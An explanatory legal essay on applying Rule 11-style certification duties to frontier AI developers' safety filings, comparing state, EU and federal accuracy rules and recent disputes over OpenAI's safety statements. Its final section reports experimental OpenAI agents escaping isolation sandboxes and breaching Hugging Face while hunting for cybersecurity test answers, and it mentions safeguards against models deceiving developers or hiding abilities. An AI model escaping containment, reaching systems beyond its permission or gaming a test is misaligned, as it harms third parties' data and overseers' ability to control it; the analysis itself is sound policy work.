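# Rule 11-style sanctions for unsupported safety filings by frontier AI developers

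## What is Rule 11, and what would it mean to apply it to AI safety filings?

Under Rule 11-style sanctions, an officer who signs an AI company's safety filing to a regulator would, roughly, certify that the company made a reasonable inquiry before making the claims in it. If a filing said "our tests show the model cannot help build a biological weapon", for example, and the company had made no such inquiry, a judge or regulator could penalise the officer who signed it.

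The proposed sanctions are modelled on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in the United States district courts, the federal trial courts. The rule is aimed at lawyers who file unsupported lawsuits, defences and motions. A lawyer breaches it by signing a filing without first checking whether it has a basis. Losing the case or turning out to be wrong about the facts is not in itself a breach.

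### The rule as it stands

Rule 11, as reproduced in Justia's *Rules of Civil Procedure*, requires at least one lawyer to sign every pleading (a paper in which a side sets out its claims or defences), written motion and other paper. A party without a lawyer must sign personally. The signer does not swear an oath. Instead, anyone who presents a paper to the court, whether by signing, filing, submitting or later arguing for it, certifies its contents to the best of their belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

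Companies normally appear through lawyers, so the rule seldom reaches a corporate officer directly. But in *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises* (1991), a Supreme Court opinion by Justice O'Connor held a client company to the same objective standard as a lawyer because the company had signed papers itself. The Court was applying an earlier wording of the rule, but the case is the closest parallel in Rule 11's history to an AI developer signing a safety claim.

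Rule 11(b) sets out four things that the signer certifies:

1. The paper serves no improper purpose, such as harassing the other side, causing delay or running up costs.
2. The legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a nonfrivolous argument for changing it.
3. The factual claims "have evidentiary support" or, if the signer specifically marks them, will likely have it after further investigation.
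4. The denials of factual claims fit the evidence or, if the signer marks them, rest reasonably on belief or a lack of information.

The requirement of evidentiary support matters most for a safety filing, and it is a fairly low bar. The drafting committee explained in 1993 that the signer certifies that evidence exists and does not promise to win on the point. Evidence strong enough to take a factual dispute to trial is sufficient. An officer who signed the sentence about biological weapons would therefore be certifying that real evidence supported it, which is much less than proof.

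Rule 11 lets a signer mark a claim as awaiting evidence because a plaintiff often cannot get the proof until the opponent has to hand over documents. The committee added that the signer must still have some basis for the claim, investigate as far as circumstances allow, and stop pressing the claim if the evidence never arrives. A developer might write, "we expect the laboratory study now under way to confirm that the model gives no useful help". But the original reason for the option fits developers poorly, because a developer already has the model and its own test results, and before a release it mostly lacks time.

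Many safety claims, including the sentence about biological weapons, are negative, and Rule 11 sets a looser standard for denials. A party may deny an allegation because, after an appropriate investigation, it has no information on the matter. If legislators copied that wording into an AI statute, a developer could do little testing and then use its lack of information to justify saying that a model lacks a dangerous capability. To prevent this, they would have to treat "the model cannot" as a factual claim that needs its own evidence.

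Enforcement usually begins with the opposing side. A lawyer who believes that an opponent has breached the rule writes a separate motion describing the specific conduct and serves it on the opponent, but does not yet file it with the court. The opponent then has 21 days, or another period that the court sets, to withdraw or correct the challenged claim. If the opponent does so, the lawyer must not file the motion. The committee introduced this correction window, known as the safe harbor, because parties had been keeping doubtful claims for fear that dropping one would look like admitting a violation. Withdrawal need not be formal. A party can, for example, candidly acknowledge that it currently has no evidence for a particular allegation.

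A judge can also start proceedings on their own initiative by ordering the signer to explain why the conduct was not a breach. The correction window does not apply in that case, but the judge should consider any correction when choosing a sanction. This route may matter more for AI safety filings than it does in court, because a regulator has no opposing party to search the filings for faults.

A judge who finds a breach may impose a sanction but does not have to. The sanction must not exceed what is needed to deter the signer, or others in a similar position, from doing the same again. The committee's examples include a reprimand, compulsory training, striking the paper, a fine, and referral to the disciplinary authorities. Because the aim is to deter and not to compensate, fines ordinarily go to the court, and the opponent recovers legal fees only if it asks for them and deterrence warrants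 it. A law firm normally shares responsibility for what its lawyers sign. One factor the committee listed for judges is how much money it would take to deter the particular person, given their means. For an AI company, that could be a very large sum.

The rule covers only papers, so it does not cover a remark that a lawyer makes for the first time in oral argument. By the same logic, an AI version would not cover a chief executive's assurance in an interview.

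### Three versions since 1938

The Supreme Court adopted the Federal Rules in December 1937, and they took effect on September 16, 1938, according to U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*. Rule 11 originally tested good faith. A lawyer's signature certified that, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge, there was "good ground to support" the pleading, and courts could discipline only wilful violations. They rarely did so. *Report on the 1993 Amendments to the Federal Rule of Civil Procedure* (Berman, Hasselbarth and Klidonas, 2010), a study for the New York City Bar, cites a count of about 25 reported cases in forty-five years. In 1983 the drafters replaced good faith with an objective standard, based on what a reasonable signer would have done. They required a reasonable inquiry into fact and law, dropped the wilfulness condition, and told judges that they "shall impose" a sanction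 for any breach. Reported cases then ran into the thousands, many of them satellite litigation, meaning disputes about sanctions with little bearing on the underlying case. In 1993 the drafters made sanctions discretionary again, added the correction window and tied penalties to deterrence. They kept the reasonable inquiry requirement and extended the signer's duty, so that a signer may no longer insist on a claim after learning that it has no merit. Since then the wording has changed only in style. The latest amendments, listed in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan's *Amendments to Federal Rules Effective December 1, 2025* (2025), did not change Rule 11.

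### Developers, evaluations, system cards and filings

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, though legal definitions vary. California's 2025 statute SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines one as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly usable model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as "large" and have additional obligations. The FRONTIER bill in the US Congress starts from the same number of operations, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, while the European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" from 10²⁵, a tenth of that.

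Developers learn what a model can do mainly through model evaluations, which are structured tests of its capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Testers may put several hundred harmful requests to a model and count the refusals, or they may check whether people with access to it plan a dangerous laboratory procedure better than people without it. Developers then base safety claims on the results. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives two typical examples: that a model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in a public test set, and that an outside team found no "uplift" (added ability) towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons above a set threshold. The paper distinguishes descriptive claims, which report a score, from normative claims, which conclude that a model is safe enough. The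 officer's sentence mixes the two, because it begins with tests and ends with "cannot". A reasonable inquiry would have to cover both the tests and the inference from them to "cannot".

Most such claims reach the public in a system card, a document that a developer publishes alongside a new model to summarise how it tested the model and what it found. California's SB 53 has made part of this custom a legal duty. A large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and may do so in a system card. Developers send other documents to the state without publishing them. METR's *Frontier AI Regulations*, a guide by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists quarterly summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services about risks from a developer's internal use of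 its models, and reports of serious incidents, which are due within 24 hours when lives are at imminent risk. "Safety filing" here means any document about a model's risks that a developer must publish by law or submits to a regulator. ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation, counts three states with statutes on frontier safety frameworks.

Outsiders can rarely tell how much work supports a statement in one of these documents. Vishwarupe and colleagues find that developers almost never publish the protocol behind a summary of outside testing for weapons uplift, or their reasons for setting the threshold where they did. They give the example of Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which came with a technical report, a risk assessment and independent evaluations. They consider it the most cooperative disclosure currently observable, yet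 Anthropic had redacted key sections of the risk report and outsiders could not reproduce the safety-relevant results. A certificate of inquiry would give the signer a reason to check beforehand that the work behind the redacted pages was worth relying on, even though the public still could not read them.

### Being wrong and not having checked

A ban on false statements punishes a filer for being wrong, while a certification of inquiry punishes a filer for not having checked. The two failures often occur together, which makes the difference easy to miss, but one appeal from Pennsylvania separates them almost perfectly.

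In November 1992 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that insiders at U.S. Healthcare had sold stock shortly before its price fell. A lawyer named Malone read the article, reviewed press coverage, financial data and the insiders' trading forms, and filed a complaint for securities fraud the same day. Two days after the article appeared, two other lawyers, Levin and Sklar, filed essentially the same complaint with different plaintiffs' names and shareholdings. They had read the article and Malone's complaint, and otherwise relied on him. The trial judge found Malone's research into the alleged fraud reasonable (though he sanctioned Malone over a separate point, the client's fitness to represent other shareholders) and ordered Levin and Sklar to pay $1,428 each for not doing adequate research of their own. Judge Greenberg (1994), writing for the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania,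 upheld those sanctions in *Garr v. U.S. Healthcare, Inc*. Malone could make the same allegations because he had researched them, and no court had decided whether they were true.

According to Greenberg, a signer who inquired reasonably is safe even if later events prove the claim wrong. But taking "a shot in the dark" makes a signer liable "even if it somehow hits the mark", because a rule that excused lucky guesses would not deter guessing. Sincerity does not help either. Bloomberg Law's *Cautionary Tales From the Kraken Litigation Sanctions Ruling* reports that a court dealing with lawyers who had challenged the 2020 presidential election held that genuinely believing an allegation is not evidence for it.

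The difference matters for AI because some safety claims are very hard to prove false. Nobody may learn for years whether a model could have helped to build a biological weapon, and the clearest proof would be an attack. But the developer's own records could show within weeks whether it ran a serious test before its officer signed. The drawback of a certification is that some false claims go unpunished. If the accepted tests are poor, a developer that ran them carefully has complied, even if its conclusion was disastrously wrong.

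SB 53 lies between the two approaches, though closer to a ban on falsehood. It prohibits "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". That last phrase resembles Rule 11's language, but under SB 53 reasonableness matters only after the state has shown that a statement was false or misleading. A developer that guessed correctly therefore has little to fear unless its wording misled readers about the testing.

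Federal judges disagree about whether to sanction a lawyer who files without adequate inquiry if the filing turns out to have merit. In *Moore v. Keegan Management Co*, decided under the pre-1993 wording, the appeals court for the western states reversed sanctions on lawyers whose complaint had eventually proved to have some merit. Judge O'Scannlain dissented on that point, relying on *Garr* and objecting that his colleagues had approved filing on a hunch. The majority's approach still applies in those states, which include California. *Johnson v. Hall*, a 2020 ruling that Alexi excerpts, repeats that a complaint is sanctionable only if it is baseless and the lawyer also failed to make a reasonable inquiry. Anyone drafting an AI version would have to choose between the two approaches. Under the western test, a developer that had skipped its biological testing could run the tests after a challenge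 and escape sanctions if the results were favorable. Greenberg's reading seems to suit safety filings better, since testing is most useful before the model is released.

### Has anyone proposed this for AI?

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply Rule 11 to developers' safety claims. The idea adapts the court rule, drawing on the new AI statutes and the certificates that other regulators already require. Most writing on Rule 11 and AI is about lawyers who file briefs citing cases that a chatbot invented. Rodriguez (2026), for example, discusses how to amend the rule and clarify its inquiry standard with those lawyers in mind.

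The closest published proposal is *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI*, a preprint first released in February 2026. It is modeled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the US law that made chief executives certify their companies' accounts after a run of accounting scandals, and it calls for personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls at AI companies. Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, has proposed legislation under which companies would certify that they comply with their own published safety frameworks and would be banned from making intentionally false or materially misleading statements about that compliance. The officer in the invented example would attest to something narrower than compliance with a framework, namely that one particular sentence about biological weapons was supported by evidence on the day of signing.

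## What happens today if a developer's safety filing is false or unsupported?

A frontier developer that makes a false claim about catastrophic risk can face a civil penalty in California now, and in New York and Illinois from January 2027. The European Commission can fine it for misleading answers to official questions, and a person who knowingly lies to the US government commits a federal crime. But most of these rules apply only after somebody has shown that a claim was false or misleading, so a developer that makes a claim without checking it may face little risk of a penalty unless somebody proves the claim wrong.

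The three state laws share most of their wording. California passed SB 53 in September 2025. New York then rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to match, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The EU's AI Act and the federal false-statements statute, 18 U.S.C. 1001, work differently.

| Law | What the developer files or publishes | Rule on accuracy | State of mind | Who enforces | Maximum penalty |
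|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Public safety framework and a report on each new model; incident reports and internal-use risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | No materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | None required, but reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Much the same, with reports going to an office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California | As in California | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
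| Illinois SB 315 (from January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | Much the same, with reports going to the state emergency management agency, plus a yearly audit report | As in California | As in California | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act (fines since August 2026) | Risk documentation and incident reports to the AI Office; answers to the Commission's requests | No incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | Intent or negligence | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
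| 18 U.S.C. 1001 (in force) | Requires no filing; covers statements to the federal government | No materially false statement and no concealment of a material fact | Knowing and wilful | Federal prosecutors | Five years in prison, plus a fine |

### California's ban and its exception

Section 22757.12(e) of California's Business and Professions Code, added by the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), bars a frontier developer from saying anything "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risk its models pose or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not misdescribe how well it follows its own safety framework, the published document that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The ban is wider than Rule 11 in one way, because it covers any statement and not only formal papers. If a chief executive falsely told an interviewer that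 the company's model could not help anyone build a biological weapon, the state could act on the interview.

The ban covers a narrow subject, though. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A false claim that a chatbot never encourages self-harm would normally fall outside the ban.

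The exception applies only if a statement was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances," so an officer's sincere belief is not enough by itself, just as it isn't under Rule 11. To decide whether a safety claim was reasonable, a court would presumably ask what testing the developer had done and how much time it had, roughly as judges do with lawyers under Rule 11.

Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry before filing, whereas SB 53 treats reasonableness as a defence when a statement turns out to be false. A developer that tests its model carefully before stating flatly that the model cannot help build a biological weapon is safe under either approach, even if the claim proves false. A developer that does no testing and makes a false claim violates both. The results differ only when the developer did no testing and its claim is either true or cannot be shown to be false.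 That developer could be sanctioned if it had to certify that it made a reasonable inquiry, but not under SB 53.

Proving falsity could take a lot of work. The attorney general would need evidence of what the model can do, from the state's own tests, the developer's records or an employee. SB 53 helps a little by protecting employees who manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation, and by requiring developers to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years. The law does not specify who must prove that the exception applies, although in civil litigation the side relying on an exception usually has to.

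The wording of a filing also matters. The officer's invented sentence began "our tests show". If the company had run no tests, that claim would be false regardless of what the model could do, and the state could penalise the company without needing any knowledge of biology. SB 53 therefore already covers the crudest kind of unsupported filing. It is much less useful against a developer that ran a few weak tests and drew a strong conclusion from them.

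Lawmakers added the exception late. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, lists it among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' objections. Without the exception, the state could apparently have penalised a developer that tested carefully and still got the answer wrong. That would have been harsher than Rule 11, which is an argument for the change.

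The same round of changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030. It also removed whistleblower protections for contractors. The committee pointed out that this would leave outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) unprotected by the bill, and they are among the people most likely to know that a test was superficial.

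The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to a $1 million fine "for a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, nearly three times as long as Rule 11 allows. The final law has no correction window, so a developer that promptly withdraws a false claim has no guaranteed protection. However, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and a court might well take the correction into account.

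Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53, and only large developers have to pay it. The law also bans frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but it sets no penalty if they do.

### New York and Illinois

New York's original RAISE Act set a different test, prohibiting developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents produced under the act, according to National Law Review. An officer who had not checked a claim would seldom know it was false, so this version would have missed most careless filings. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, and signed an agreed amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety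 and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops "knowingly" and adopts California's ban and exception almost word for word.

New York's amendment made a false statement easier to prove. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

RAISE does have one accuracy rule with no exception for good faith, but it doesn't cover safety claims. A large developer must file a disclosure statement giving its names, addresses, main owners and contact people. If it submits false information there, the state office can charge it $1,000 for each day it fails to correct it. A daily charge encourages quick correction, as Rule 11's 21-day period is meant to do, and lawmakers could in principle attach one to safety claims. The office may also write rules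 and consider additional reporting requirements. That might let it ask for a description of the testing behind a claim, but it is less clear whether it could demand a signed certification.

Illinois comes closest to requiring a signature. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026, according to *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026), a notice from ISACo, an association of Illinois counties. The law repeats California's ban and exception. From 2028, it also requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, and the lead auditor must sign the report to certify its results.

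That signature covers the audit and not the developer's original claim, and no officer of the developer has to sign anything similar. The auditor must still report whether the developer has substantially complied with the whole section of the law that contains the ban on false statements. Auditors will have access to unredacted documents and will presumably have to look at some of the evidence for the safety claims. But if they found a claim with no evidence to support it, they might have no violation to report unless the claim was also false or misleading, or the developer had broken its own framework.

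### Europe's fines for bad information and missing tests

Of these laws, only the EU's AI Act punishes negligence directly. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models for intentionally or negligently supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" when the Commission requests it. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2, 2026.

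The word "incomplete" lets the Commission fine a developer for leaving information out, a power that the American statutes mostly lack. If it requested all of a developer's biological evaluations and received four reassuring ones, but not a fifth that had gone badly, it could fine the developer even though every page it received was accurate. A company's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send. Under Rule 11, responsibility usually starts with the lawyer who signed.

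More importantly, the AI Act requires the testing itself, which no American law does. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods, and carry out and document adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. A provider that skips this work breaches the Act even if everything it has said about the model is true.

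The details are in a code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a summary for laboratory staff, lists what the code expects evaluators to have: adequate computing power and staff, suitable access to the model (which may include a version with few safeguards), and enough time, with at least 20 business days recommended. Developers must normally also bring in independent evaluators, unless the new model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. Companies that decline to sign, as Meta did, must show compliance in another adequate way.

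This is the closest current AI law comes to a duty of reasonable inquiry. Unlike under Rule 11, no named person vouches for any particular sentence. The Commission would judge the company's testing programme as a whole, and a company with a sound programme can still badly overstate a conclusion.

### Lying to the US government

Congress has not yet required frontier developers to file safety claims. But under 18 U.S.C. 1001, it is a crime to "knowingly and willfully" make a materially false statement, or conceal a material fact, in a matter within federal jurisdiction. This applies even if the speaker was not under oath and no law required the statement. An individual can go to prison for up to five years, and an officer faces no personal penalty as serious under any other rule in the table.

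Most careless filers lack the required state of mind. An officer who signs a claim without checking it, but believes it is true, has not lied. Prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge through wilful blindness, but the Supreme Court's standard in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) is demanding. The person must have believed that a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. An officer who cancelled a biological test because an early result looked alarming might meet that standard, but one who never thought to order the test would not.

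The crime also depends on who receives the statement. It would not normally cover a summary sent to California's Office of Emergency Services, because that is a state body. It could cover an incident report if California accepted federal reporting in place of its own, as SB 53 allows, because the report would then go to a federal agency.

Developers have had more occasions to make such statements since June 2026, when an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government can examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Volunteering for the testing would not protect a developer's staff if they knowingly gave federal testers a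 false account of a model's abilities. It is harder to tell whether the framework itself requires developers to support their claims, because as of early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

### Attempts to displace the state laws

The three state statutes may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has contested every federal move of this kind since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. EPIC's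 claim about the president is well supported, since an executive order is not a statute and cannot cancel a state law by itself. An agency can sometimes override state law, but only with authority from Congress.

Congress could override state AI laws directly. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would displace them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could override all three frontier developer laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good by displacing too much state law.

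In July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the sponsors' announcement on Capitol Releases, it would replace differing state rules with one set of federal requirements on how developers disclose, audit and report catastrophic risks. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day, which the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could enforce. If a court treated an uncorrected filing as a continuing violation, taking a month to correct it could cost a developer up to about $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for one violation in California.

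The bill went to House committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there. Until Congress acts or a court intervenes, developers must comply with the state laws. If Congress displaced those laws without replacing them with an accuracy rule, 18 U.S.C. 1001 would be the only American law in the table still in force, and it does not cover system cards that a developer merely publishes.

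### Unsupported claims that escape

Current law does not penalize claims that a developer had no good grounds to make but that nobody can show to be false. For example, a developer could truthfully write "we found no evidence that the model helps with biological weapons" after running a demanding laboratory trial or after spending an afternoon asking the model a dozen questions. What testers find depends heavily on elicitation, the effort they make to draw out a model's full ability, and the state laws set no minimum for it.

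A developer's own framework may set a minimum, and the states can penalise a large developer for breaking its framework even if it has said nothing false. This closes part of the gap. But the developer writes the framework, and the California committee observed that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for its contents, so a developer that promises very little testing can easily comply with its framework.

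A court might also find a bare claim misleading because readers assume that serious work lies behind it. The Supreme Court reasoned this way about securities filings in *Omnicare* (2015), where it said that a company that declares its conduct lawful without consulting a lawyer may mislead investors, even if it sincerely holds that opinion. California's courts could read "misleading" in SB 53 similarly, but they don't have to. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated advertising claims as deceptive if the advertiser had no reasonable basis for them, and it does not have to prove the claims false. That approach could cover a system card that a developer used to sell its model, but it would be a poor fit for a technical report to a regulator.

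Judgements about risk are even harder to challenge. If a developer writes that the remaining risk from a model is "low", a regulator would struggle to prove otherwise, since the word has no agreed threshold and the absence of a disaster proves little. Claims that go out of date are a separate problem. SB 53 exempts a statement that "was" reasonable when the developer made it, and the state laws contain no general duty to correct a published safety claim after a new test undermines it. Under Rule 11, a lawyer may not keep arguing for a claim after learning that it has no merit.

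Coverage may be weakest for models that a company uses internally before releasing them. The risk summaries that large developers send to California about such use are confidential, so outside researchers cannot check them. The federal false-statements law does not normally apply, because the recipient is a state office. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could therefore file a reassuring summary every quarter after very little investigation, and California would be unlikely to find out unless an employee came forward.

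## What have the first disputes over safety statements turned on?

The first public disputes over developers' safety statements have mostly concerned what a company promised and what it left out. In February and September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its published safety rules. In November California sued OpenAI over its assurances about how it tested and contained experimental models. OpenAI has defended its conduct each time, and no court or regulator has publicly ruled on the accusations. A certification of reasonable inquiry would probably have changed little in the Midas Project's two disputes. It fits the California lawsuit better, because part of that case concerns confident factual claims that someone at the company could have checked.

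### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous promise

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated it as the company's first model with "High" cybersecurity capability under the Preparedness Framework, the document in which OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities and sets safeguards for each level. OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards", which were mainly protections against human misuse, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations and restricting suspicious accounts.

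The Midas Project argued that the framework also required protections against the model itself, to detect whether it deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's allegation that OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before release. If so, OpenAI would have violated SB 53 as well as its own policy.

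OpenAI had raised the issue itself, late in the system card, where it wrote that it had recently realised the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and it did not think the model had that ability. It told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

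OpenAI and its critics disagreed less about what the company had done than about what it had promised to do. Rule 11 requires only that a lawyer's reading of the law be nonfrivolous, even if it is wrong, and a judge would probably treat a company's reading of its own framework in much the same way. The Midas Project made a better point when it said that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release, but a certification would not have forced OpenAI to do so.

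The claim about autonomy, by contrast, is factual, and a certification would cover it. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have evidence of long-range autonomy. It also admitted that it had no robust tests for such autonomy and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks that a model performs through a command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the conclusion.

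The other evidence in the card is mixed. Irregular, an outside security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in its suite of multi-stage cyber operations. But OpenAI described the model's results in simulated networks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it still producing new findings after tens of hours of work. Rule 11 requires only evidentiary support, so OpenAI's evidence would probably have been sufficient.

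A judge might still have asked why OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent when it had no robust way to rule that out either. An officer who had to sign for the autonomy claim would have had a reason to notice this difference before release, and either order better tests or state that OpenAI did not know whether the model had the capability. The benefit would have been modest, since OpenAI had already disclosed the weakness of its tests.

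The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no public enforcement action over the model appears to have followed. The argument resumed in July, when Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported new doubts about whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same kind of safeguard. By August, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Clearer wording would do more than a signature to prevent this dispute from happening again.

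### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as the framework that SB 53 requires. It covers four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI sets out three tiers of increasing capability for each kind except harmful manipulation, for which it describes no tiers and calls its approach "exploratory".

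In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that none of the system cards mentioned the tiers. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, while the newer document showed how its practices fitted particular legal requirements.

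OpenAI promised less in writing than the accusation implies. The company says it uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes "details" of its assessments when a model launches. It never expressly promises to publish a tier for every model in every category. A lawyer defending OpenAI would start with that wording, and the dispute might then resemble the one in February.

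The cyber tier may also matter less than it seems. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework in *Path to Astra*, published two days before the model's system card. OpenAI's description of that level, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance, closely matches the highest cyber tier in the newer document, so anyone who compared the two could work out the likely tier.

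No such comparison is possible for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk. Yet OpenAI states in the newer document that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does include a section on alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The card records that OpenAI revised this section on September 9, six days after publication, to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable. The correction was useful and prompt, but it did not assign a risk tier.

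An officer could honestly have certified every sentence in the Astra card without mentioning loss-of-control tiers. Rule 11 covers the claims in a paper and mostly leaves the opposing side to supply missing facts. In this case, a small nonprofit had to supply them by comparing the documents.

To cover omissions, the officer would also have to certify that the filing is complete. The certificate might state that the filing reports the result of every assessment the developer's framework promises, and gives a reason for any that is missing. OpenAI would then have had to give a loss-of-control tier for Astra or explain why one was not practicable. SB 53 already requires summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, but it doesn't make a named person check that the set is complete.

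A regulator could also reach the same gap through OpenAI's framework, which is itself a safety filing because the law requires developers to publish one. The framework's statement that OpenAI "currently" estimates loss-of-control risk is a factual claim. If an officer had certified that sentence in May, a regulator could have asked to see the estimates. Whether OpenAI had them would be much easier to settle than how much detail a system card should contain.

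California has announced no separate action over the missing tiers. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office said it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law more broadly, but by then it was mainly interested in an attack on another company.

### People v. OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of experimental models, with some safeguards reduced to reveal their full abilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models got around controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. It says nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly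 two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and reported that they had accessed five customer datasets.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in isolated sandboxes strong enough to contain them. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped. According to the state, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

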